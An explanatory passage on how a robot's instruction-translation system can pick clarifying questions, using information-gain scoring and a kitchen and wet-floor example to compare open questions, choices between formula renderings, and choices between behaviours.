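They tested the method on programming tasks, where the questions were test cases and a correct program supplied the answers. After four questions, models that chose questions by this rule wrote correct programs more often than models that simply wrote a question. Questions about what output a given input should produce were more informative than questions about whether a given output was right, but a person would need more effort to answer them. The rule helped stronger models less.

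In a guessing game about animals, the rule worked better when every sampled animal counted equally than when the program weighted them by the model's probabilities. This matters for translation because the formula a model produces most often can be wrong. If four out of five translations contain the same error, counting each group of equivalent formulas once keeps the minority formula under consideration.

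The rule can only compare the candidate formulas it is given. If all eight formulas allow the forbidden shortcut in pair E, a question about the shortcut yields 0 bits of information, so the rule would never select it. The rule also doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong translation. A question about when the robot should beep can score as high as one about whether it may drive across a wet floor, unless the designer gives more weight to dangerous differences.

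### Three ways to ask about pairs D and E

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a study of robots that ask for help, prompts a model to write one concise question that presents the available options. The options can be descriptions of formulas or examples of behaviour. The robot can also ask an open question without options.

| Form of question | Pair D | Pair E |
|---|---|---|
| Open | What should I do if the floor never dries? | When may I enter the kitchen? |
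| Choice between renderings | Stay out until the floor is dry, and it must dry at some point; or stay out for as long as it is wet? | Visit the charger and then the dock, and stay out of the kitchen until you reach the dock; or stay out until you reach the charger, and from then on until you reach the dock? |
| Choice between behaviours | The floor stays wet all week and I never go in. Is that acceptable? | After an alarm, I go to the dock, through the kitchen to the charger, and back to the dock; or round the kitchen to the charger, then to the dock. Which follows your instruction? |

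All three work for pair D because the user has information that the translator lacks. But the system has to identify which part of the instruction is in doubt, because if it only asks "What do you mean?", the user may repeat the sentence.

For pair E, the user will probably answer the open question with "After you have done both", which repeats the words the translator has already misread. Unlike the users in Ye and Yin's correction loop, this user has not seen any mistake to explain.

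Asking the user to choose between renderings is risky because the wrong one sounds more like the instruction. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme tested this kind of choice by giving people up to ten paraphrases of possible programs. People picked a paraphrase in 93 cases, and their picks corrected five wrong programs but replaced four right ones with wrong ones. Many of the bad choices were between paraphrases that seemed to mean the same thing but came from slightly different programs.

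Asking the user to choose between two behaviours shows them the forbidden trip through the kitchen. To answer, they only have to remember the instruction. A program can then easily apply the answer by discarding every candidate formula that accepts the rejected run or rejects the chosen one. If no candidate survives, the translator can try again with both runs in its prompt, and the program can test the new formula on them before passing it to the planner.

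This works only if the system has a reason to ask, and it has none when the translator repeats the same mistranslation of pair E. For every new instruction, the system could instead mutate the translated formula to make a rival and ask the user about a trace that distinguishes the two. To limit interruptions, it could skip formulas whose structure the user has already confirmed. But if the translator misreads a new instruction as a familiar one, the resulting formula would have a confirmed structure, and the robot would act on it without asking.
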